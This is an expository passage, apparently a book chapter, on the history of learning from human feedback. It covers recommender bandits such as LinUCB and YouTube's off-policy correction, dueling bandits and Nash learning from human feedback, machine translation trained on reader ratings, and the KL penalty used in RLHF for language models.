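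Bayesian personalised ranking, a method from 2009, learns from pairs of items. It assumes that customers prefer each item they bought to each item they did not buy, but assumes nothing about their preference between two bought items or two unbought ones. The model gives every item a score for each user and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between two scores into the probability that the user prefers one item to the other. Training applies the same logarithmic penalty that chatbot developers later used to fit reward models, plus a second penalty that discourages extreme scores.

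In one version, the score comes from two short lists of numbers, one describing the user and one describing the item. The program multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. For a user with (2, −1) and a film with (0.5, 0.3), the score is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

Rendle and colleagues tested Bayesian personalised ranking on 426,612 purchases from an online shop and on a sample of Netflix ratings with the star values removed. They hid one item from each user's history and checked how often the model ranked it above items the user had not chosen. The method beat the others on both datasets. On the Netflix data, it did about as well with lists of 8 numbers as an earlier method did with lists of 128. Both methods calculated scores in the same way, so the improvement came from training on pairs.

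The pairs are less trustworthy than those from the eye-tracking study or from paid raters. A rater has read both answers, and a searcher has probably seen the result they skipped, but a shopper may never have seen the item that the method counts as the loser. Items the shop rarely displays will lose most of their pairs, so the model will rank them low. The hidden purchases can't reveal this problem because they come from the same shop, with the same displays.

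### LinUCB and the exploration bonus

In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated choosing a news story as a contextual bandit problem. They worked on the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one story from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. The reward was 1 if the visitor clicked the story and 0 otherwise.

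Their algorithm, LinUCB, calculates a score for every story a and shows the visitor the one with the highest:

score = xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of six numbers describing the visitor. Five measure how closely the visitor resembles five groups of readers, and the sixth is always 1. The weights θₐ turn this description into a predicted chance of a click. The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus, and α scales it. The matrix Aₐ grows each time the site shows the story, so the bonus shrinks as the story reaches more visitors like this one. A story that many sports fans have seen can still have a large bonus for someone who reads about politics.

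The calculation is easy to follow if every visitor has the same description, a single 1. After n showings, the predicted click rate is the number of clicks divided by n + 1, and the bonus is α / √(n + 1). With α at 0.2, two stories might compare like this:

| | Established story | New story |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 999 | 24 |
| Clicks | 50 | 1 |
| Predicted click rate | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Bonus | 0.6 points | 4.0 points |
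| Score | 5.6% | 8.0% |

LinUCB shows the new story despite its lower click rate because 24 showings are too few to rule out that it is better. The new story's uncertainty bonus shrinks as it is shown more, so if its click rate stays at 4%, the established story overtakes it after about 150 showings.

The usual alternative, ε-greedy, shows a random story on a fixed share of visits and the story with the highest estimated click rate on the rest. The random picks still include stories that past clicks have shown to be unpopular.

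### Testing on old records

Li and colleagues tested their algorithms on a log of visits on which Yahoo had picked the story at random. They went through these visits one by one:

1. The algorithm sees the visitor's description and picks a story.
2. If Yahoo had shown that same story, the algorithm learns whether the visitor clicked, and the visit counts towards its score.
3. If Yahoo had shown a different story, the researchers discard the visit.

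When there are 20 stories to choose from, the method keeps about one visit in 20. Yahoo chose stories at random, regardless of the visitor, so the remaining visits are a fair sample. Li and colleagues proved that the click rate calculated from them is correct on average. The proof treats visits as independent, so the method would miss any effect a recommender has on what its readers want later.

The researchers ran each algorithm on about 36 million recorded visits from one week in May 2009. They imagined a site that lets an algorithm experiment on part of its traffic and shows everyone else the story with the highest current estimate of its click rate. The table gives the second group's click rates as multiples of the rate for random stories. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

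| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ignoring who the visitor is | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Exploration bonus, ignoring who the visitor is | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Exploration bonus, separate copy for each of five groups | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB with some weights shared between stories | 1.730 | 1.482 |

LinUCB's widely quoted gain of 12.5% is the increase from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of it came from taking any account of the visitor, since a simpler algorithm run separately for each group of visitors gained 11.6%. LinUCB's advantage was clearest when data were scarce. The version with shared weights could then apply what it had learned from one story to another, and it gained 20.1%.

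### Correcting for the old system's choices

Few sites can show random stories to many visitors. Suppose instead that an old program chose story A for 90% of visits and story B for 10%. Its log shows 45 clicks on A in 900 showings and 8 clicks on B in 100. A learner that just adds up clicks will favour A.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each reward by the probability, or propensity, with which the old program chose that action. Clicks on rarely shown stories then count for more. If the old policy is β and the new one is π, the estimated reward per visit is

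V(π) = (1/n) Σ r × π(a | s) / β(a | s)

For the policy "always show B", each click on B has a weight of 1 / 0.1, or 10, and each click on A has a weight of 0. The estimate is 8 × 10 / 1,000, or 8%. For "always show A", each click on A has a weight of 1 / 0.9, and the estimate is 5%. The estimate for a policy that shows each story half the time is 6.5%.

In this example, dividing clicks by showings gives the same answers as weighting. Weighting is needed when the old program showed B to some kinds of visitors more often than others. Suppose it showed B to 900 of 1,000 sports fans, who clicked 90 times, and to 100 of 1,000 other visitors, who clicked twice. B's click rate is 92 / 1,000, or 9.2%, but that mostly reflects sports fans. Weighting gives (90 / 0.9 + 2 / 0.1) / 2,000, or 6%, which is the rate to expect if everyone sees B.

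The method can fail in several ways:

- If the old program never showed a story to some kind of visitor, the log has no clicks to reweight.
- If it showed a story very rarely, a few lucky clicks can dominate the estimate. Even in the first example, B's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, so 100 showings don't establish that B is better than A.
- If the recorded propensities are wrong, so are the estimates. Recording B's propensity as 20% instead of 10% would halve its estimate to 4%.
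- In a sequence of choices, the full correction multiplies the ratios for every step. Ten ratios of 2 give a weight of 1,024.

Capping the weights, a common remedy, makes the estimate steadier but biases it. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a formula for a correction that minimizes the random variation without adding bias.

### YouTube's correction

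YouTube had most of these problems. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a recommender that chose from millions of videos. It learned from the logs of several older recommenders, which the team did not fully control and which had not recorded how likely they were to recommend each video. The reward depended on what users did over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video that nobody clicked received a reward of zero.

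In a small simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy favours the worst ones, choosing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, the learner ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. It picks items 5 and 6 most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. With the correction, it learns to choose the best item every time.

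For the full system, Chen and colleagues multiplied each training update by π(a | s) / β(a | s). They estimated β with an extra output on the recommender's neural network, trained to predict which videos the older systems would show. To keep the weights manageable, they used only the ratio for the current choice, not those for later choices, and capped the weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They also tried a KL penalty that kept the new policy close to the old one, but it didn't improve results further. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) restores some of the later ratios by multiplying them over several steps.

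YouTube shows many videos at a time, so a policy that puts all its probability on one favourite is not ideal. If the system draws K videos, a video with probability π appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training on that probability multiplies each update by a further factor:

K(1 − π)^(K − 1)

When K is 16, the factor is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1%, and less than 0.1 for one with a probability of 30%. Training therefore stops promoting a video once it is likely to appear somewhere on the page, which leaves room for other videos.

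The team tested each change on live users:

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data from users who received partly random recommendations | +0.07% | not given |
| Correcting for past choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Allowing for several videos per page | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Correcting for past choices also nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the old system's top-ranked videos, which is good evidence that the system had been repeating its own earlier choices. It is less clear whether users were better off. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but people who watch more videos in the same time may be abandoning them sooner. The team also counted the next change as an improvement, although it slightly reduced the number of videos viewed while increasing viewing time.

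### Dueling bandits

A search engine can also compare two ranking programs by mixing their results on one page and seeing which program's results get more clicks. If each program gets an equal share of the top places, neither gains an advantage from users' trust in the first result.

In 2009, Yue, Joachims and other researchers turned such comparisons into a learning problem called dueling bandits. The learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. An algorithm by Yue and Joachims compares the current ranking program with slightly altered versions and moves towards a version that wins, without needing numerical rewards from users.

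Most early work on dueling bandits assumed that one option beats every other. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, argue that this is often false, even when each person's preferences are perfectly consistent. Take three readers who rank three front pages:

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
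| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever page the site chooses, a majority would prefer another.

Dudík and colleagues tested how common this is by comparing up to 136 ranking programs. The chance that one program beat all the others fell rapidly as they added more programs. However, the cycles were usually small, and the clicks came from a model of users.

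Their solution is to choose at random, with probabilities that no rival can beat. Let P(a, b) be 1 if a always beats b, −1 if it always loses, and 0 if they are even. The method looks for probabilities w(a) such that

Σ w(a) P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b

They call such a mixture a von Neumann winner, after the mathematician whose theorem guarantees that one always exists. With the three front pages, the von Neumann winner shows each one a third of the time. It is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an option and the more popular one wins. Shelton had used an equilibrium to combine the wishes of Cobot's users, but in that game the players were the users.

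A simpler idea would be to choose the option that wins the most pairings, but duplicates can change the result. If somebody adds a copy of A, C gains an extra win because it beats both A and the copy. C then wins the most pairings, although nobody's opinion has changed. The von Neumann winner instead splits A's third between A and its copy.

One way to find the mixture is to have two copies of a learning algorithm compete, each rewarded when its option wins. In the simulated search data, the mixture usually contained one or three programs and never more than five.

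### Nash learning from human feedback

Language models raise the same problem. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most theoretical work on RLHF accepts this restriction because it often simplifies the mathematics.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a random person would prefer the first. They aim to find a policy that no other policy beats. This is the von Neumann winner again, although the paper doesn't cite Dudík and colleagues.

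Their main example has three groups of people, each with one firm preference and no opinion about the other pairs. With convenient numbers, it looks like this:

| Group | Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | B over A |
| 2 | 35% | A over C |
| 3 | 35% | C over B |

People without an opinion choose either answer half the time, so B beats A in 65% of comparisons, while A beats C and C beats B in 67.5% each. A reward model gives A the highest score because A wins slightly more than half of its comparisons. A policy trained only on that score will always answer A. If group 1 grew to 36% and the others shrank equally, the policy would switch entirely to B. The Nash policy answers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time, and these shares change gradually as the group sizes change.

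Munos and colleagues consider the mixture fairer to people with different tastes. It avoids ignoring two of the answers, but each user gets an answer chosen at random. A chatbot that could identify a user's group could do better than either policy. A KL penalty would also make the sudden switch in ordinary RLHF more gradual.

A second argument for preference models is that the probability that people prefer one particular answer to another does not depend on the rest of the training data. When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer's score depends on which other answers people compared it with, so the old scores may no longer be right once a policy changes during training and produces new answers. A preference model trained on few examples can still estimate the probability badly.

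During training, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first answer wins, minus a half, with a KL penalty. If the opponent is just the current policy, training can cycle, like two rock-paper-scissors players who always counter each other's last move. Munos and colleagues therefore use an opponent partway between the current policy and the starting model. In a simplified setting, they proved that the policy then converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty included.

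In a summarisation test judged by PaLM 2, a larger language model, the best Nash policy beat one trained by ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. A policy trained against copies of itself beat the RLHF policy 48.9% of the time, and one trained only to beat the starting model did so 14.8% of the time. The researchers warn that these figures don't show which approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. The test also didn't show that people's preferences between summaries were cyclic.

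*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) revisits training a policy against itself and identifies a possible source of instability. It adds a stabilising step, proves that the new method converges, and applies it to large language models.

### The order of two answers

Munos and colleagues suggest starting the preference model from a language model asked to choose between "answer 1" and "answer 2". Their mathematics requires that the order of the answers make no difference, so if A beats B 70% of the time, B must beat A 30% of the time. A judge with a position bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, would break this rule.

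Joachims and colleagues' test of swapping the top two results also works for such a judge. Suppose it chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. The average, 65%, is a fairer estimate of A's quality, and the 30-point gap shows how much the order matters. Swapping requires twice as many judgments, but a developer who always put the new model's answer first would record a win rate of 80% and could not tell how much of it came from the order.

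## Machine translation trained on readers' ratings

A search engine shows ten results at once, but a translation service usually shows one translation. A reader's score shows how good that translation was, but not whether another would have been better. This makes translation a contextual bandit problem with an enormous number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of twenty words.

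From 2016, researchers at Heidelberg University and elsewhere studied whether translation systems could learn from readers' ratings. These systems normally learn from reference translations, which people have to write. Rating a translation takes much less time than writing one, and website users may do it for free.

### BLEU and the first experiments

Most of the early experiments had no human readers. A program scored each translation against a reference that the learning system never saw, usually with BLEU, the standard automatic measure. BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with the reference:

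BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and so on. B penalizes translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "the train leaves at nine" and the system writes "the train departs at nine". Four of its five words and two of its four pairs match, but no sequence of three words does, so this good translation scores 0. Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over a whole test set, or adjust the formula when they score single sentences.

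In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016), Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy had a system pick a translation at random, according to its current probabilities, and receive one score for it. The worse the score, the further the system moved away from translations of that kind. This raised BLEU on news articles from 25.8 to 27.1. A dueling bandit, trained on which of two translations was better, reached 27.3. The researchers still preferred single scores, because comparisons need twice as much feedback and users might not be willing to give it.

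The following year, Amazon and Heidelberg University ran a public competition in this setting (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017, *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*). Systems received about 1.3 million lines of product descriptions one at a time and got a single score for each translation. Some systems that learned from the scores eventually caught up with strong ones that had been adapted to the subject in advance.

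### Raters with simulated faults

Human scores are less consistent than BLEU. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested how much this matters by distorting automatic scores in three ways. One way was to add random noise, which they based on 7,200 translations, each rated by several people. When a translation's average rating was 50 out of 100, individual ratings commonly ranged from 20 to 80.

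| Simulated fault | Change to the true score s (from 0 to 1) | Effect on the system's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | Rounded to a few levels | None with six levels or more |
| Inconsistency | Random noise as large as in the human ratings | About 30% smaller |
| Harsh or generous raters | Raised to a power between 0.25 and 4 | Up to 10% smaller in most cases, but 35% smaller for Chinese with the harshest raters |

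When the ratings were not distorted, the average score of the system's translations rose by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. Ratings limited to 0 or 1 still produced a gain of at least a point. Inconsistent ratings reduced the gain the most, but the system still improved.

These raters were easier to learn from than people in one respect, because their random errors cancelled out over many ratings and even the harsh raters ranked translations correctly. The system had already seen over 95% of the training sentences with their reference translations, so the gains mostly show that it could improve earlier answers. On new sentences, BLEU rose by 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese.

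### eBay's star ratings

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from actual customers. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let shoppers rate the translations from one to five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the same titles. Their average ratings had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). Customers gave a title for bean seeds one star, for example, while the experts gave it an average of 4.7. Customers may have been rating the product, its picture or the sale instead of the translation. Disagreement among the experts also partly explains the missing correlation. Their agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, perhaps because many titles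 were strings of keywords.

| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.4 |
| Learning from the star ratings | 28.2 |
| Learning from the same ratings, randomly shuffled | 28.2 |
| Imitating only translations with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the recorded translations | 34.5 |

The system learned no more from customers' star ratings than from random numbers. Imitating eBay's own translations helped a great deal, however customers had rated them, because the starting system had not been trained on product titles.

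The researchers also fitted a reward model to the star ratings. In a mild case of over-optimisation, one system trained with it gained 1.5 points of predicted customer approval while its BLEU score stayed the same, because the reward model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

Customers' searches were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers assumed that a good translation would contain the search words. For example, a customer looking for a bicycle lock typed "candado", but the system had translated "lock" in the title as "cerradura". Rewarding translations that used the customers' words raised a measure of how well titles matched searches from 63.2% with imitation alone to 68.1%, while BLEU rose by only 0.1. The researchers had to combine this reward with imitation because a system trained on the reward alone would have learned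 to write only search terms.

Kreutzer and colleagues blamed the failure of training on star ratings on the ratings' unreliability. In a simulation on product titles, training on automatic scores raised BLEU from 28.4 to 30.2, and shuffling those scores removed the gain. The simulation also used translations from the starting system, whereas customers had rated translations from a different one. But the customers' ratings didn't correlate with expert opinion, which is enough to explain the failure. Collecting more ratings reduces the random noise that Nguyen and colleagues simulated, but it doesn't help if people are rating something other than translation quality.

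### Five points or two translations

The eBay result led some of the same researchers to ask how to collect more reliable feedback. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used 400 sentences from German TED talks, each with two English translations. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations separately on a five-point scale. Fourteen others saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Each group judged a quarter of its material twice to check whether people's judgments were consistent.

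The researchers also standardised each rater's scores around their own average, much as PARADISE did with measurements of telephone calls. If a harsh rater gives three translations 1, 2 and 3, and a generous one gives them 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Feedback | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
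|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choices between two translations | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Standardised ratings, 8 most consistent of 16 raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Choices, 5 most consistent of 14 raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Ratings and pairwise choices were about equally reliable to begin with. People who chose between translations agreed with themselves more often than raters did, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also found the task slightly easier (5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale). Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of errors, while people making choices struggled with pairs that were similar or equally bad.

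Standardising only works when each person rates many translations. A customer who rates a single title has no average to subtract.

### From 800 translations to a better system

Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted reward models to both kinds of feedback. For ratings, they minimised the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores, and for choices they used the Bradley-Terry formula. To keep the models from memorising the small number of examples, they added 90,000 other translations scored automatically with BLEU.

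A good reward model should give high scores to translations that need few edits to match the reference. The second column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strong this relationship was on new translations. The last column shows the BLEU score of a translation system trained on each model's predictions.

| Feedback behind the reward model | Correlation with fewer edits | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | – | 27.0 |
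| Human choices | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Human ratings | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Simulated choices | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Simulated ratings | 0.26 | 28.2 |

Human ratings therefore improved the system by 1.1 points, but by only 0.5 when it learned from the recorded ratings without a reward model. A reward model can score translations that nobody has rated, so the system could try five translations of each sentence. The researchers kept these close to the system's most probable translations, where the reward model's predictions were more reliable. Language-model developers later used the KL penalty for a similar purpose.

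The gain is small compared with the seven points that full training on reference translations of TED talks would have brought. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from human ratings. The 90,000 automatic scores may have contributed a good part of it, and Kreutzer and colleagues did not report a test using only those scores.

### How far the result against comparisons goes

A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2021), concluded that in translation, comparisons are not easier to judge than single outputs. It cited the agreement figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures apply only after dropping half of the raters in one group and nearly two thirds in the other, with a different cut-off for each. With all raters included, agreement is almost the same for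 both tasks.

The evidence from the reward models is stronger, but it is mostly not about human reliability, because choices also did worse than ratings when a program supplied both. One reason is that 800 translations provide 800 ratings but only 400 pairs. Another applies only to the simulation, which used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn BLEU scores between 0 and 1 into preferences. Under that formula, a translation scoring 0.6 beats one scoring 0.2 only 60% of the time, so the simulated choices contained little information.

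In Christiano and colleagues' robot and Atari tests, comparisons had a clear advantage only where rewards varied greatly in size, which helps to explain when comparisons or ratings work better. Five-point ratings have a narrow range, and standardising makes them more uniform still. Ratings are therefore a reasonable choice when the same people judge many items on a short scale. The translation study casts doubt on a general rule that comparisons are better, but it covers only 30 students, one pair of languages and one small dataset, too little to show that ratings are generally better.

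### Logs without exploration

Commercial translation services always show customers the most probable translation, to avoid showing ones they expect to be worse. Their logs therefore contain no experiments with other translations. Propensity weighting can't correct for this, because the system chose every logged translation with probability 1 and every alternative with probability 0. Earlier theoretical work had shown that learning from such logs is impossible in general.

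A simple approach is to maximise the average reward, weighted by the probability π that the new system gives each recorded translation y of a sentence x:

(1/n) Σ r × π(y | x)

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that training a translation system on logged rewards can go badly wrong. Suppose the log contains translations of three different sentences, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Raising the probability of any of these translations increases the total reward, so the system does best by reproducing all three, including the bad one.

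One remedy is to divide by the sum of the probabilities:

Σ r × π(y | x) / Σ π(y | x)

Reproducing all three translations now scores 0.6, and dropping the bad one raises the score to 0.85. But also dropping the translation with a reward of 0.8 raises the score to 0.9, so the system learns to avoid a good translation. The formula also doesn't determine what the system should write instead, which might be worse than what it dropped.

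The fuller remedy adds a reward model that estimates the quality of translations outside the log. The system can then move towards promising alternatives. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested both remedies with automatic scores:

| Method | Gain in BLEU, TED talks | Gain in BLEU, news |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the sum of probabilities | 0.7 | 0.9 |
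| Adding a reward model | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Adding a reward model with an adjusted weight | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Logs that did include random choices produced similar gains. The researchers suggest that ordinary text provides some exploration by itself, because the same word appears in many sentences and the system translates it differently depending on the context. This helps only with alternative translations that the old system used somewhere.

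Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, tried the approach with people. Their system turned questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for a map database. Few people can read such queries, so the researchers converted each one into simple statements about details such as the town and the type of place. Nine users marked these statements as right or wrong, taking 16 seconds per query on average.

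Dividing by the sum of probabilities made no difference when each query was marked only as entirely right or not. Combined with separate marks for the parts of a query, it raised the accuracy score from 57.5 to 58.4. Nearly half of the queries were partly wrong, and the separate marks let the system learn from them. The gain is modest, but there were only about 1,000 queries. With simulated marks on 22,765 queries, the same method gained seven points.

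### Riezler's warning

Stefan Riezler, who worked on most of these studies, drew a general lesson from them in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2019 essay from Heidelberg University. Programs trained by reinforcement learning had recently beaten people at Go and Atari games, where rewards are accurate and practice is unlimited. Human feedback, by contrast, is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misdirected. Riezler argued that a recent list of obstacles to practical reinforcement learning, which included limited data and poorly defined rewards, severely understated this human factor.

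Riezler also objected to "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons. Researchers often cited a 1927 psychology paper by Louis Thurstone instead of testing whether comparisons worked better for their own task. His counterexample was the translation study, including its higher agreement for ratings after filtering. That evidence is too weak to show that ratings are generally more reliable, but his complaint requires only that whether comparisons work better can vary from task to task, which the robot and Atari results also suggest.

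Riezler recommended fitting a reward model to a small amount of reliable feedback and then using that model for as much training as necessary. He also wanted systems to choose which kind of feedback to request, since a correction provides more information than a score but takes more effort to give.

### Ratings and comparisons for chatbots

Chatbot developers mostly collected comparisons rather than ratings. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If guessing would have produced 50% agreement, that is about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is closer to the result for the translation study's most consistent raters than to the result for its full group, though the two studies measured agreement slightly differently. The figure also doesn't show whether the same contractors would have agreed more or less if they had given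 ratings.

Ordinary users usually see one answer, so their feedback resembles eBay's star ratings. What they are rating can be unclear, as with the "Love" reactions that Han and colleagues studied in 2025. Averages can also mislead because so few people respond, as in Morandi and Viswanathan's 2026 simulations. Standardising only adjusts the scores people give, so it can't correct for those who don't respond.

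Comparisons by paid raters avoid this problem and also remove differences in how people use a scale. Eldagla and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that few other individual differences may need correcting in such data. These advantages favour comparisons when a developer can pay people to read two answers. When the only feedback comes from users who see a single answer, the developer first has to check whether their ratings are related to quality, as the eBay researchers did.

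## How language models took up learning from human feedback, 2019 to 2022

In July 2019, Riezler published his warning about the human factor, and an MIT-led group described chatbots that learned from their users' reactions. In September, OpenAI applied Christiano and colleagues' method to a language model. The MIT-led group and OpenAI both limited how far training could change a model, using a penalty that Natasha Jaques and others had earlier tried on computer-generated music.

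### A penalty first used on melodies

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a neural network that wrote melodies by predicting the next note. Such networks pick up the style of their examples, but their tunes wander and repeat notes too often. To improve the tunes, they used reinforcement learning with rules of music theory as the reward. But rules describe only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and training on them alone could erase what the network had learned from real music. The researchers therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised the new one when its predictions differed from the copy's. Listeners found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

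This reward came from a program, but rewards learned from people are incomplete too, so the same penalty suits them. In the form that language-model developers adopted, the full reward for answering prompt x with answer y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

- r is the reward model's score for the answer.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives this answer.
- ρ is the probability that the reference model, a fixed copy from before this training, gives it.
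- β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. An answer that has become half as likely gains 0.07. The model mostly writes answers that training has made more likely, so on average it loses points. The penalty is named after the average of this logarithm, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

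The best possible policy for this reward has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

If the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer answer scores 1 point more, the best policy gives the rarer answer 23% of the time when β is 1, 45% when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.1. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of 0, whatever its score.

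Solving the formula for r gives β ln (π / ρ) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. By then, researchers included staying close to the original model in their definition of RLHF.

### Chatbots trained on signs of enjoyment

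*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to conversation. The researchers put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 user messages, each paired with the chatbot's reply. Users could vote individual replies up or down. The researchers also looked for implicit signs of enjoyment, such as positive words, long conversations and the number of times a user typed "ha".

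They then trained new chatbots on these records alone. Ordinary Q-learning does badly at this because it values each action by the best action that could follow, and the action with the highest estimate is often one overrated by chance. A system that can try the action soon corrects the error, but one that learns only from old chats can't. A chatbot choosing among 20,000 words has many chances to make such errors. The KL penalty reduces the risk by favouring replies that resemble ordinary conversation.

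Ninety paid participants talked to the new chatbots and rated them on five qualities, each out of 7. The chatbot trained with ordinary Q-learning scored 11.9 in total, while the three trained with a KL penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7. The reward included points for asking questions, and the chatbot trained without the penalty asked one in every reply. Its replies ran to the maximum length and made little sense.

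The researchers also trained a separate chatbot on each signal, always with the penalty:

| Signal used as the reward | Total rating, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's messages | 15.4 |
| Chatbot asks questions | 14.7 |
| Number of words the user types | 13.7 |
| Sentiment improves during the conversation | 13.6 |
| Length of the conversation | 13.6 |
| Up and down votes | 13.0 |
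| User's laughter | 13.0 |
| Reply similar in meaning to the user's message | 12.4 |

Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals work better than explicit votes, which users gave too rarely to be very useful. Sentiment scored well ahead, but laughter and similarity did no better than votes, and asking questions is the chatbot's behavior rather than a user's reaction. Each total also had a margin of error of about 1.5 to 2 points, so chance could explain most of the differences.

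The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the model they had started from, but people did not rate their quality higher. The researchers attributed this to their signals covering only part of what makes a conversation good. Their discount factor of 0.5 may also have contributed, because each word counted as an action and a reward five words later kept only 3% of its value. Knox and Stone had noticed similarly low discount factors in earlier work with human rewards.

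### Paid raters and GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used paid raters instead of users. They started with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages, and gave it four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description. The others were to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Workers hired through the company Scale AI read four outputs at a time and picked the best one. The reward model extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

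P(option 1 is best) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

The style tasks needed little feedback. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model produced text that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. In 77% of comparisons, they also preferred it to text from a model trained on an automatic measure of sentiment.

Raters judged only the style, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed it, the model produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

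The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, as the students in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study had, so the scores needed standardising. The scores also drifted during training, because raters adjusted to the changing quality of the outputs. This closely resembles the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues had found among dog trainers two years before. Choosing among four outputs largely avoids the problem, as does comparing two clips.

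### Summaries that copied

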